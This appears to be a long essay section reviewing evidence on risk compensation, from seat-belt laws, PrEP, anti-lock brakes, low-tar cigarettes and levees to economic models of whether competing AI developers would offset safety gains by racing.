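Britain made seat belts compulsory in the front seats of cars on 31 January 1983, and use rose within weeks from about 40% to about 95%. In the best-known analysis, published in 1986, Andrew Harvey and James Durbin modelled the trend and seasonal pattern in monthly casualties from 1969 onwards and estimated how far casualties departed from that pattern after the law. Deaths fell by about 18% among drivers and 25% among front-seat passengers, but rose by about 8% among pedestrians, 13% among cyclists and 27% among rear-seat passengers, whom the law didn't cover.

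The 8% rise in pedestrian deaths is much better evidence for risk compensation than anything in the American studies. Pedestrians made up nearly a third of British road deaths, so the rise offset a good part of the gain from seat belts. Adams argued from these figures that the law had moved danger from drivers to other people. He also pointed out that Britain had tightened enforcement of drink-driving law in 1983, which may explain some of the lives apparently saved in the front seats.

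The rise among back-seat passengers is too large for careless driving to explain convincingly. If it came entirely from more severe crashes, one would expect a similar rise among pedestrians. Some passengers may have moved to the back to avoid wearing a belt, which would put more people at risk there without any change in driving. The law also applied to the whole country at once, so Harvey and Durbin had no comparable region without a law. Their results could therefore include the effects of anything else that changed in early 1983, and Cohen and Einav criticise this type of study for that reason.

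### Helmets, vaccines and HIV drugs

Outside traffic research, most of the evidence comes from systematic reviews, in which researchers gather all the studies on a question that meet set standards. Eleni Mantzari, James Rubin and Theresa Marteau used such reviews in their 2020 BMJ analysis, written when some officials feared that face masks would make people careless about other precautions. They found six community trials of masks that had also measured hand washing, covering more than 2,000 households. People who were given masks didn't wash their hands less, and in two of the trials they reported washing them more. However, none of the trials was designed to test for risk compensation, and none measured how close people stood to each other. Aranguren and colleagues later found a small effect on that distance in Paris.

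Mahsa Esmaeilikia and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of bicycle helmets in 2019. Eighteen did not support the idea that people in helmets take more risks, three had mixed results, and two, both from the same laboratory, supported it. In many of the studies, people with helmets rode more safely, but that may only be because careful people choose to wear them. These comparisons could therefore miss cyclists who ride a little faster than they would have without a helmet.

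Research on the HPV vaccine has the same weakness, but its results are very consistent. In a 2016 review of 20 studies, Monica Kasting and colleagues found no evidence that vaccinated people went on to have riskier sex or more sexually transmitted infections. One likely reason is that fear of HPV never restrained people much. A teenager who has barely heard of the virus, or who worries more about pregnancy, has no reason to behave differently once she is vaccinated.

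HIV is different, because fear of it was a major reason for gay men to use condoms. Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is a drug that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. In an ordinary drug trial, participants don't know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, so they can't change their behavior in response to being protected. In the English PROUD trial, which Sheena McCormack and colleagues published in 2016, participants knew whether they were getting PrEP. The trial randomly assigned 544 men who have sex with men, along with a few transgender women, to get it either immediately or after a year.

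Some of those who got the drug immediately took more risks. After a year, 21% of them reported receptive anal sex without a condom with ten or more partners, compared with 12% of those still waiting. But only 3 people in the immediate group caught HIV, compared with 20 in the other group, a reduction of 86% after adjusting for follow-up time. Since the people in the immediate group knew they were protected, this figure already includes the effect of their riskier behaviour.

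Michael Traeger and colleagues found similar changes in behaviour when they reviewed 17 studies in 2018. In most of the studies that measured condom use, people had more sex without condoms after starting PrEP, and rectal chlamydia became more common. PrEP doesn't protect against chlamydia, so its users get the driver's protection but also bear the pedestrian's added risk. They are much safer from HIV and somewhat more exposed to other infections, most of which doctors can cure.

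PROUD is useful for the argument about AI because it shows a clear behavioural response and a large net benefit in the same group of people. The same change in behaviour might have cancelled out the benefit of a much less effective drug.

### Cars that brake and steer themselves

Newer safety technology takes over part of the driving. For example, automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a car is about to hit something. In January 2025, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, a group of carmakers working with NHTSA, reported that cars with the system had 49% fewer crashes in which they ran into the vehicle ahead, based on data from 98 million vehicles. The reduction was 46% for models from 2015 to 2017 and 52% for models from 2021 to 2023. The version that detects pedestrians reduced crashes with pedestrians by only 9%.

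These figures come from ordinary roads, so they include the effect of any tendency for drivers to rely on the brakes, but we can't tell from them how large that effect is. Still, a driver gains very little by depending on the system, because it acts only at the last moment and most people would rather not risk it failing.

Partial automation gives drivers much more opportunity to compensate. It steers and keeps a safe distance for long stretches, while the driver is supposed to watch the road and be ready to take over. In July 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, reported no convincing evidence that partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars prevented crashes, although simpler features such as emergency braking did prevent them.

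Two further IIHS studies, from September 2024, suggest a reason. Drivers who used Volvo's and Tesla's systems for a month often did other things while the car steered. In the Tesla study, 14 drivers triggered 3,858 warnings to pay attention over about 12,000 miles, and they learned to respond before the warnings escalated. The drivers certainly relaxed, but it is harder to say whether they lost a real safety gain, because steering assistance may not have made driving much safer in the first place. It is mainly a convenience, though some buyers think otherwise.

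### How the results compare

The offset in the table is a share of the measure's expected benefit wherever the evidence allows an estimate.

| Measure | Design | Estimated offset | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| US car safety rules | Peltzman: projection from national figures | About 1 | No fall in deaths |
| US car safety rules | Crandall and Graham: new estimates from figures over time | Some, much smaller than the engineering effect | Fewer deaths |
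| US seat belt laws | Cohen and Einav: states compared over time | None detected outside cars; up to about 0.4 possible | 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year if use rises from 68% to 90% |
| US primary belt laws | Anderson and colleagues: same design, up to 2019 | Roughly 0.2 to 0.6 at most inside cars; mixed results outside | 5 to 9% fewer deaths in cars |
| British seat belt law | Harvey and Durbin: monthly figures before and after | Partial, with more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists | 18 to 25% fewer deaths in front seats |
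| Bicycle helmets | Review of 23 studies | Little or none | Not part of the review |
| HPV vaccine | Review of 20 studies | None found | Not part of the review |
| PrEP | Randomised trial without a placebo | Riskier sex, small loss of benefit | 86% fewer HIV infections |
| Emergency braking | Crash records for 98 million vehicles | Unknown | 49% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead |
| Partial automation | Crash and insurance data; month-long driving studies | Unknown, but drivers pay less attention | No clear fall in crashes |

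Only Peltzman's study found an offset near 1, and he no longer defends its methods. The other studies that could measure an offset found one that was partial or too small to detect. This supports the factual premise of Shah's objection, although most of this evidence is compatible with an offset of a fifth or a third.

The safety measures that researchers have studied may be more successful than safety measures in general. Researchers can study a seat belt law over decades because states kept it. A device that plainly made people less safe might disappear before anyone had collected enough data to publish, and a company that abandons a product has little reason to explain why. Researchers could study anti-lock brakes, one of the better-documented disappointments, because the brakes stayed on the market.

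Nearly all the people in these studies are individuals deciding how to drive, cycle or have sex. Collman was concerned with companies and regulators, whose responses the belt studies mostly leave out. Cohen and Einav adjusted for each state's speed limit, and estimated that limits of 70 miles per hour or more were associated with about 9% more deaths among people in cars and 19% more among people outside them. If a legislature had raised its speed limit because belts made driving seem safer, their method would have attributed the extra deaths to the speed limit rather than to belts.

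## Safety measures whose benefit was largely or wholly lost

Most of the safety measures described so far worked. A few others have a reputation for failing because people cancelled the whole benefit by taking more risks, and anti-lock brakes are the best studied of these.

### Anti-lock brakes

In an emergency, many drivers press ordinary brakes so hard that the wheels lock. A car with locked front wheels slides straight ahead whichever way the driver steers. Anti-lock brakes release and reapply the pressure many times a second, so the wheels keep turning and the driver can still steer. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) describes tests in which expert drivers made 494 emergency stops with the system on, and the vehicle never began to spin. Stopping distances were typically 14% shorter on wet asphalt or concrete and 5% shorter on dry concrete,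 but 28% longer on gravel.

Evans (1998), in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, cites a prediction that fitting antilock brakes to every car in Germany could cut severe crashes by 10 to 15%. This benefit is much smaller than a seat belt's, and by the break-even formula, drivers would cancel it by taking only 11 to 18% more risk.

Aschenbrenner and Biehl's *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes the best-known test of anti-lock brakes, which took place in Munich. Risk homeostasis predicts that the brakes would not reduce accidents. To test this, the researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with and without them, so careful drivers couldn't choose the safer cars. They collected accident records from 1981 to 1983, and data on acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. They identified six ways in which drivers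 compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

Drivers with and without anti-lock brakes had about the same number of crashes, but of different kinds. According to Evans, who worked for General Motors, the crashes that the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than the ones they prevented, so the brakes may have reduced total harm. Wilde, who saw the trial as strong support for his theory, reported no difference in severity between the groups. He also reported that drivers with anti-lock brakes took bends more sharply, kept to their lane less accurately and had more near misses.

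The randomised trial was too small to reliably distinguish a full offset from the 10% reduction in accidents that engineers might have hoped for. Wilde gives the total as 747 accidents. If the two groups drove equally far and had about half the accidents each, chance alone could make one group's rate 15% higher or lower than the other's.

Charles Farmer and colleagues at IIHS used American crash records, which cover far more cars, to compare cars from the last model year without anti-lock brakes with those from the first year that had them as standard. In crashes from 1993 to 1995, the cars with anti-lock brakes had 28% more fatal crashes in which they ran off the road. More people died inside these cars and fewer outside them, with little change overall.

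Kahane and Dang repeated the comparison with records from 1995 to 2007, adjusting for airbags, which many models had gained at about the same time. The table gives their estimates for passenger cars.

| Type of crash | Change with anti-lock brakes |
|---|---|
| All fatal crashes | −1% (could easily be zero) |
| Fatal, running off the road | +9% |
| Fatal, running off a wet, snowy or icy road | +34% |
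| Fatal, hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | −13% |
| All crashes, including minor ones | −6% |

Measured in deaths, the whole benefit disappeared, but it is much less clear that drivers lost it by taking more risks. Drivers who compensate by going faster should endanger pedestrians most, as Peltzman thought they did after the car safety rules, but here pedestrians became safer. This doesn't rule out compensation, because better brakes also help drivers avoid pedestrians.

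Many early owners didn't know how to use antilock brakes. The pedal vibrates when the brakes engage, and some drivers may have taken their foot off it in alarm or pumped it as they would with ordinary brakes. From 1995 the government and the car industry told drivers to keep pressing. The increase in fatal run-off-road crashes then dropped from 28% to 9%. If drivers had been relying more on the brakes as they got used to them, the problem should have grown. But the campaign also warned drivers not to expect shorter stops and not to corner faster, so it may have corrected some overconfidence too.

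David Harless and George Hoffer found that almost all the early increase in fatal crashes involved drivers who had been drinking. From 1993 to 1995, drinking drivers with anti-lock brakes had 64% more fatal crashes than expected, while sober drivers had 11% fewer. The increase among drinkers had also disappeared by 1996 to 1998. Harless and Hoffer thought drunk drivers had been especially bad at using the new brakes.

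Researchers who looked for riskier driving found only a little. NHTSA measured speeds at the roadside, and drivers with anti-lock brakes drove slightly faster on average at every site, but the difference was too small to be statistically significant. Simulator studies and recordings of ordinary driving gave little sign that people had become more aggressive. TRL, a British transport research organisation, found more accidents among women and older men who drove cars with anti-lock brakes, even when they knew about the system. TRL suggested that some of these drivers might not be able to press the pedal as hard as younger men.

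Some of the harm involved no mistake by the owner. Evans estimated that cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to hit the car in front on wet roads, but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less room to stop, and that driver may have ordinary brakes.

Kahane and Dang couldn't explain the remaining 9% increase, but they expected electronic stability control to outweigh it. Stability control brakes individual wheels when a car starts to slide, even if the driver does nothing. They estimated that anti-lock brakes and stability control together would reduce fatal crashes by 15% in cars and 27% in vans and light trucks. Stability control is built on the same components as anti-lock brakes, which an engineer who had looked only at the death figures in 1996 might have abandoned.

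### Low-tar cigarettes

Cigarettes are a better example of an almost complete loss. American manufacturers began adding filters and changing the design in the 1950s, and the average tar yield fell from about 38 milligrams per cigarette to about 12 by the late 1990s. The US National Cancer Institute's Monograph 13, a 2001 review, found no convincing evidence that these changes had improved public health.

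A machine measured tar and nicotine yields by taking a puff of fixed size once a minute. Manufacturers lowered the yields partly by making tiny holes in the filter, which diluted the smoke with air. Smokers wanted a certain amount of nicotine, so they took bigger puffs, smoked more of each cigarette, or covered the holes with their lips or fingers, often without realising it. They could get as much tar from a "light" cigarette as from an ordinary one.

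Jeffrey Harris and colleagues (2004) followed nearly a million American adults from 1982 to 1988. People who smoked medium-, low- and very low-tar filter cigarettes had similar risks of dying from lung cancer, and only smokers of high-tar unfiltered cigarettes had a clearly higher risk. If anything, this comparison should favour light cigarettes, since people who worry about their health are more likely to choose them.

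Much of this isn't risk compensation in the strict sense. A smoker who takes deeper puffs because he wants nicotine would do so even if he thought the new cigarette was just as deadly. There was also probably little benefit to lose, because few people smoked in the way the machine measured.

Switching to light cigarettes instead of quitting fits the definition better. Many smokers switched because they believed light cigarettes were safer, and some might otherwise have quit. In a national survey from 2000, Hilary Tindle and colleagues found that people who had used light cigarettes to reduce their health risks had about half the odds of having quit, compared with people who had never used them. People who find it hardest to quit may also be the most likely to try a substitute, so light cigarettes may not have caused all of that difference. But even a small reduction in quitting could have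 outweighed their health benefit, which was close to zero.

Smokers didn't discover the mistake from experience, because lung cancer takes decades to develop and they can't feel how much tar they inhale. The manufacturers had no incentive to correct it. In 2006 a US federal court found that they had known smokers inhaled light cigarettes more deeply but had still promoted them as less harmful. Congress later banned words such as "light" and "mild" from the packets.

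### Stock-car racing and parachutes

Racing drivers have a much better reason to take risks than ordinary drivers. *Notes on risk compensation* points out that going a little faster can make a racer much more likely to win, which is why racers are so far from their ceiling. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit (2007) studied NASCAR, the main American stock-car racing organisation, and found that drivers raced more recklessly as their cars became safer. Adam Pope and Robert Tollison (2010) found a similar response to a device that stops the driver's head from snapping forward in a crash.

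Economists like this example because race records, unlike national totals of road deaths, show who crashed, in which car and under which rules.

Safety can improve even when crashes increase. Four drivers in NASCAR's national series died between May 2000 and February 2001, the last of them Dale Earnhardt. NASCAR made head and neck restraints compulsory in October 2001, and no driver in its top series died in a race over the next two decades. Tracks also installed softer walls and the cars changed, so the improvement can't be credited to the restraints alone, but any extra risks drivers took didn't bring the death rate back to its old level.

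If safety measures halve the chance of injury in a crash, but drivers respond by taking more risks and have 20% more crashes, injuries fall to 60% of their old level. The extra crashes cancel a fifth of the expected reduction in injuries, an offset share of 0.2. Someone who counted only crashes would think the measures had backfired.

Skydiving is a closer match for risk homeostasis. In the 1990s, many skydivers began to carry a small computer that opens the reserve parachute if they are still falling fast near the ground. Vic Napier and colleagues (2007) found that fewer people then died from opening a parachute too late or not at all, but more died while landing under a working parachute. The total number of deaths stayed roughly the same. Skydivers had taken up smaller, faster parachutes, which are more exciting to fly but make mistakes near the ground much more dangerous.

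It is hard to know how much of this change the automatic opener caused. Parachute designers were improving their products anyway, and experienced jumpers might have bought faster parachutes just because they had become available. The opener can't save anyone from a bad landing, so carrying one gave a clear-thinking jumper no reason to land faster. It might still have had that effect if it made jumpers feel safer in general, or if they were willing to accept a certain total amount of danger.

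The United States Parachute Association recorded 10 skydiving deaths in 2023, compared with about 30 a year in the 1990s, so skydivers evidently didn't keep returning to one fixed level of risk.

### Naloxone

Naloxone reverses an opioid overdose if someone gives it in time. In the 2010s, American states passed laws that made it easier for drug users, their families and pharmacists to obtain or supply it. Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee used the different dates of these laws to estimate their effects. In a 2018 working paper, they reported more opioid-related theft, more visits to emergency departments, and no overall reduction in deaths, with a 14% increase in deaths in the Midwest. They suggested that naloxone had made opioid use less dangerous and so encouraged more of it.

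Many public health researchers objected. Some of the increase in hospital visits would be expected if naloxone works, because people who would have died at home survive and go to hospital. Fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, was spreading through the drug supply in the same years and reached different regions at different times. If it arrived in a Midwestern state soon after that state passed its law, researchers comparing dates could mistakenly attribute fentanyl deaths to the law.

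Naloxone laws are also a poor measure of how much naloxone people have. Rahi Abouk, Rosalie Pacula and David Powell (2019) found that overdose deaths fell by about a third in the later years after states let pharmacists supply it on their own authority, while weaker laws had little effect. Alexander Walley and colleagues (2013) studied Massachusetts towns that trained people to recognise an overdose and gave them naloxone. Overdose death rates were 27% lower in towns with some training and 46% lower in towns with more than in towns with none. The towns weren't chosen at random, but we would expect this pattern if naloxone saves lives.

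The incentive to take more risk is weak too. People who overdose usually can't give themselves naloxone, so they depend on someone else being there with it. If it works, they are likely to wake up in withdrawal, which is miserable. Some users may take larger doses because a friend with naloxone is nearby, but many would have to do so to cancel the benefit of such an effective drug. The evidence for a full offset is therefore much weaker here than it is for cigarettes.

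### Levees

A levee is a bank that keeps a river off the surrounding land. It stops smaller floods, so the land looks safe and people build on it. Those who respond to the levee include councils, builders, insurers and national governments. When a bigger flood comes over the top or the bank breaks, there is much more to destroy. Geographers have warned about this "levee effect" since at least the 1940s.

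Meng Ding and colleagues (2023) estimated how commonly levees attract building across the United States by comparing the growth of towns before and after levees were built. Urban expansion on the protected floodplains sped up by 62%, compared with 29% in the surrounding counties. This suggests that the levees attracted building, though planners also put levees where they expect a town to grow.

The effect on total risk depends on whether we measure the average loss or the worst one. Suppose a river floods a town one year in ten and does $10 million of damage each time, an average of $1 million a year. A levee then reduces flooding to one year in a hundred.

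| Property on the floodplain | Damage in one flood | Average damage per year | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $10 million | $0.1 million | 0 |
| 5 times as much | $50 million | $0.5 million | 0.44 |
| 10 times as much | $100 million | $1 million | 1 |
| 20 times as much | $200 million | $2 million | 2.1 |

Property has to grow tenfold before the average loss returns to its old level, and Ding and colleagues found far less growth than that over a few years. But each new house adds to the damage from a single flood. A town that can recover from a $10 million flood every decade may not recover from a $50 million one, even though its average loss has halved. The growth offsets only part of the levee's benefit in dollars, but the levee may still have made the town less likely to survive.

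Official rules can add to risk compensation. In the United States, once the federal government accepts that a levee will hold back a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any year, most homeowners behind the levee are no longer required to buy flood insurance. Builders there are also exempt from many of the rules for flood zones. Yet the chance of at least one such flood during a 30-year mortgage is about 26%.

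The rules also depend on somebody judging the levee correctly. In Natomas, a low-lying part of Sacramento, developers built thousands of homes after the government accepted the area's levees in 1998. Engineers later found that water could seep under the levees, and new building largely stopped in 2008, by which time tens of thousands more people were living there.

Levees are sometimes built to promote development. According to the planning researcher Raymond Burby (2006), when the US Army Corps of Engineers justified a hurricane protection project for New Orleans in the 1960s, 79% of the benefits it counted were to come from new development on the protected land. Hurricane Katrina flooded much of that development in 2005. The planners had deliberately used the added safety to allow more building, as a driver might use better brakes to arrive earlier, but the people who later bought the houses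 may not have understood this trade-off.

Towns don't have to respond this way. Ding and colleagues found that the levee effect had weakened since the late 1970s, and they attributed this to better floodplain management. A council can forbid building behind a new levee, which is easier than stopping smokers from inhaling more deeply.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example with fine particles high in the atmosphere. Critics worry that research on it will weaken efforts to cut greenhouse gas emissions. This case differs from the others because nobody has used the technology on a large scale. If governments cut emissions less because of the research and the technology then fails, they will have increased the risk and gained no protection.

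Experiments with members of the public have had mixed results. Christine Merk and colleagues (2016) told some of more than 650 German participants about particle injection, then let everyone buy carbon offsets with their own money. Those who had heard about it bought more offsets, perhaps because a plan to dim the sun made climate change seem more serious. Todd Cherry and colleagues (2021) asked Americans how they would vote on a carbon tax and found that hearing about solar geoengineering didn't reduce support for the tax. But Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues (2019) found that people who read about geoengineering as a major solution to climate change supported emission cuts less than people who read about it as a minor one.

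How much protection people think they are getting seems to affect how careful they are. A frightening last resort may make them more careful, while an apparent cure may make them less careful.

None of these experiments tested governments or oil companies, whose decisions matter far more. In 2008 the American politician Newt Gingrich promoted geoengineering as a cheap alternative while opposing a bill to limit emissions. He would very probably have opposed the bill anyway, so this is not good evidence of the effect. A government that wants to delay emission cuts can likewise find plenty of other reasons.

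If governments did rely on geoengineering, they might end up like the town behind its levee. The particles would hold off the warming from continued emissions as long as someone kept replacing them. If a war or political dispute stopped the programme for long, decades of postponed warming could arrive within several years.

### When to expect a large offset

The American injury researcher James Hedlund reviewed the evidence on risk compensation in a 2000 lecture and proposed four conditions for it. As the Belgian road safety research centre Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006) summarises them, people compensate for a measure only if they notice it, it affects them, they have a reason to change their behaviour, and they are free to do so. By "affects" he meant that the measure changes how a task feels, what people think of it, or how dangerous it seems.

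Some safety measures succeed because people don't notice them and so don't compensate for them. Drivers feel better brakes every time they use them, but they don't see a shatterproof windscreen doing anything, and *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* gives it as an example of a measure that doesn't invite faster driving. An experiment in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016) casts some doubt on this explanation. Participants wore an eye-tracking camera attached to either a helmet or a baseball cap. Those in helmets took more risks in a laboratory task, though they thought of the helmet only as a camera mount and it couldn't have protected them from anything in the task. The effect may not carry over to real dangers, but it suggests that people can respond to protection without thinking about it.

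People notice seat belts but respond to them very little, so noticing a measure isn't enough to make people compensate for it. Hedlund's second condition may explain why, since a driver feels no effect from a belt until he crashes, whereas brakes change how the car handles. In a study of taxi drivers by Sagberg and colleagues, *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), the drivers compensated more for anti-lock brakes than for airbags, which fits this explanation. Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid cites several other researchers who found the same difference between measures that prevent crashes and measures that make crashes less harmful.

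People also need something to gain from taking more risk. A racer can win by driving harder, and a builder can sell houses on a field that used to be flood-prone, but a driver gains almost nothing by relying on emergency braking, and few teenagers were avoiding sex because of HPV. Rune Elvik, a Norwegian road safety researcher, makes the related point that people are more likely to compensate for the removal of a danger if it had already been making them careful. For example, drivers slow down on a narrow road, so widening it will probably lead them to speed up.

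The levee effect can be weak where councils enforce strict building rules, because people are less free to respond to the protection. Drivers can compensate easily because the police rarely catch somebody who goes slightly too fast. But being free to respond doesn't mean people will respond much. Cyclists can ride as fast as they like, and *Risk Compensation: A Male Phenomenon?* reports a trial in which men rode at 19.2 km/h with helmets and 16.8 km/h without them, while women's speeds hardly differed. The researchers thought the men's extra speed was unlikely to cancel the helmet's protection.

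PrEP is the clearest example of a measure that meets all four of Hedlund's conditions and still protects its users. They know they are taking it, it removes a fear that had changed how they behaved, they have an obvious reason to use condoms less, and nobody stops them. They take more risks, but they end up much safer from HIV. The conditions help to predict whether people will respond, but the response can cancel the benefit only if it is large compared with the protection.

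| Measure | What people gain by taking more risk | Protection if behaviour stays the same | Benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-lock brakes | Faster or less attentive driving | Small | All of it in deaths, less in other crashes; cause disputed |
| Low-tar cigarettes | More nicotine, no need to quit | Close to none for most smokers | Nearly all |
| Racing safety equipment | A better chance of winning | Large | Probably only part |
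| Automatic parachute openers | Faster parachutes | Large, but for one kind of accident | Perhaps all at first, not later |
| Naloxone | Little | Large if someone else is there | Disputed, probably small |
| Levees | Cheap land to build on | Large against ordinary floods | Part of the average benefit; the worst floods do more damage |
| PrEP | Sex without condoms | Very large | Small |

The two measures that most clearly failed, anti-lock brakes and low-tar cigarettes, were also weak. Elvik expects people to respond more to more effective measures, which would offset more of the benefit, but a very effective measure also has much more benefit to offset. Levees are the main exception, because people can keep building houses on a floodplain for decades, while a driver soon reaches a speed at which going faster isn't worth it.

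People also overestimated the protection in several of these cases. Smokers thought light cigarettes were much safer than they were, many drivers thought anti-lock brakes would shorten their stops on any surface, and home buyers in Natomas trusted levees that engineers later found inadequate. PrEP users, by contrast, could be fairly sure how much protection they had, because large trials had measured it. Offsets can be large even without a false belief, as racing drivers probably understand their cars very well, but a false belief can make people lose more safety than they meant to give up.

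Levees, and perhaps geoengineering, also replace frequent small losses with rare large ones, which removes the experience that keeps people careful. People in a town that floods every ten years remember why nobody builds by the river, but after 50 dry years behind a levee, most residents have never seen a flood. Emergency braking also prevents small accidents, but avoiding ten minor crashes doesn't make the eleventh any more dangerous.

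## Whether competition makes the offset complete

Most of the people in these studies weren't competing with anyone. An ordinary driver gains nothing when somebody else gets home later. Racing drivers do compete, and they took more risks as their cars became safer, though probably not enough to cancel the benefit. AI developers also compete, for much larger prizes, so they might take enough extra risk to cancel a safety gain that ordinary drivers would mostly keep.

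### The safety-performance tradeoff model

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modelled this possibility in a 2022 working paper. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, a page from the Centre for the Governance of AI, introduces the model with a hypothetical puzzle. Researchers discover how to align many, but not all, AI systems with little loss of performance, and they tell every company and government. The puzzle is why, several years later, the systems that companies release are just as risky as before.

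In the model, a firm that accepts more risk can build a more capable system, as long as it avoids a disaster. The breakthrough makes a system of any given performance safer, but it also lets the firm reach higher performance at its old level of risk. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the web app with Trager, accepts that risk compensation usually removes only part of a safety benefit, as with seat belts and bicycle helmets. It argues that AI is different because competing firms will use the safety gain to get ahead of their rivals, which can remove the whole benefit.

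A small invented race shows how. Two identical firms each choose a capability, C for one and D for the other, and a firm's chance of winning is its share of the total. Only the winner's system can cause a disaster. It is safe with probability exp(−C/S), the formula from Trammell's single-developer model, where S is the amount of safety work. If winning safely is worth 1 to a firm, and losing is as bad as a disaster and worth 0, the first firm wants the highest value of

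C/(C + D) × exp(−C/S)

As a firm adds capability, the first factor rises at a proportional rate of D/(C(C + D)) and the second falls at a proportional rate of 1/S. Since the firms are identical, C equals D, and the two effects balance at C = S/2. The chance of survival is then exp(−0.5), or 61%, whatever the value of S. If researchers double the amount of safety work, both firms double their capability, so neither gains on the other and the risk stays the same.

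Suppose the rivalry is milder, and each firm values a safe win by the other half as much as its own. Each then chooses C = S/4, and the chance of survival rises to 78%, which still doesn't depend on S. In this race, the strength of the rivalry determines how much risk the firms accept, but the offset share is 1 in both cases.

Safety work starts to help when the firms reach the ceiling, which Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary. The table shows the invented race with a ceiling of C = 3 added.

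| Safety work (S) | Survival, fierce rivals | Survival, milder rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61% | 78% |
| 6 | 61% | 78% |
| 10 | 74% | 78% |
| 12 | 78% | 78% |
| 20 | 86% | 86% |

The fierce rivals reach the ceiling at S = 6, and all further safety work makes them safer. The milder rivals don't reach it until S = 12. Raising S from 6 to 10 makes the firms that care less about a disaster safer, but not the more careful ones. Modeling Cooperation draws the same conclusion from the original model. Small safety improvements are most reliably useful when companies aren't safety-conscious, because those companies are probably at the boundary already. If companies are fairly careful, only the largest improvements are sure to reduce risk.

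This is not an argument for careless companies, because the milder rivals are at least as safe in every row. It also assumes that careless companies use the new technique, which they may not do unless it has almost no downside for them. Modeling Cooperation notes that a safety improvement could help researchers develop technologies that push the boundary outwards, in which case some compensation would occur even there.

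The model can also produce an offset share above 1, but only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and a particular mathematical formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation calls both assumptions restrictive and thinks this outcome is highly unlikely in practice.

### When performance costs money

In the invented race, the only downside for firms of increasing capability is added risk. Real developers also have to buy computing power (compute), which changes the result.

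Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model firms that buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. Better performance raises a firm's chance of winning but makes its system harder to keep safe. The main question is what happens when compute gets cheaper. Let α be the percentage by which a system's safety rises when the firm spends 1% more compute on safety, β the percentage by which performance rises when it spends 1% more on performance, and θ the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1%. For identical firms, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely if

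θ > α/β

Cheaper compute helps with both safety and performance, so this isn't yet a case of cheaper safety. But we can use the same equations to see what happens when only safety gets cheaper. Take two identical firms with α = β = 0.5 and θ = 1, each of which might independently cause a disaster, and assume that a disaster costs a firm nothing except the prize. Let s be the odds that a firm's system is safe, so that s = 2 means it is safe two times out of three. Solving for the firms' best choices gives

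s²(s − 1) = 2a²

where a measures how much safety a unit of compute buys compared with how much performance it buys.

If s starts at 2, the chance that neither firm causes a disaster is 44%. A technique that doubles a would raise this to 64% if the firms spent the same as before. Instead they spend slightly less on safety and about 80% more on performance, so s rises only to 2.9 and the chance to 55%. The offset share is about 0.44. The firms compete just as they did in the invented race, but extra performance now costs money as well as reducing safety, so they stop before they have offset the whole safety gain.

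Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, divide resources between speed and safety instead. Giving every firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but it can make a catastrophe either more or less likely, depending on how many firms there are. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, extra resources may improve safety when there are only a few firms, because they then have room to spend on both. A technique that makes safety cheaper also leaves a firm with resources to spare, so its effect may depend on the number of firms in the same way. (This is only an analogy, since cheaper safety also changes what each firm gets for its money.)

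In a crowded market, the firms in this model keep racing even when they expect success to leave them worse off. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Because these firms are barely holding back for safety, they have less room to offset a safety gain by taking more risk.

Competition can even encourage safety when customers pay for accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) studies a company that supplies a model to other businesses, which bear some of the cost when it goes wrong. The paper concludes that competition among those businesses generally leads the supplier to invest more in safety, because it can charge them more for a safer model. This may well apply to a chatbot that gives customers wrong information, but is much less likely to apply to a catastrophe, because most of the victims would never have bought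 anything.

### Faster safety progress or a smaller danger

Whether safety work speeds up a race can also depend on what the work achieves. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh imagine two firms whose capability is safe up to a threshold, which rises steadily as safety research advances. If either firm exceeds it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by staying at the threshold as it rises.

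We can compare the two for firms that always move together. Suppose their profits grow at a rate m when they race, and the threshold rises at a fraction g of full speed. If they pace themselves, their profits grow at g × m with no risk. If they race, their profits grow at m, but they face a yearly risk h of losing everything, which has the same effect on expected profits as cutting the growth rate by h. Pacing is better for them if g × m is more than m − h, or

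h > (1 − g) × m

With m = 20% and g = 0.5, pacing is better than racing if the yearly risk is above 10%. If the risk is 8%, the firms prefer to race. Research that speeds up safety progress to g = 0.75 lowers the cut-off to 5%, so the firms would then prefer to pace themselves. They give up less by waiting because the threshold is moving faster.

A different kind of research has the opposite effect. Suppose the risk beyond the threshold is 12% a year, so the firms prefer to stay within it, and researchers then find a way to cut that risk to 8%. The firms now do better by racing, and their risk rises from zero to 8% a year, much like that of a developer entering the dangerous valley.

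Both effects remain in the full analysis, which also includes each firm's temptation to get ahead of the other. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, and a smaller danger makes racing more likely. But even when safety research advances almost as fast as capability, each firm may still race if it expects the other to.

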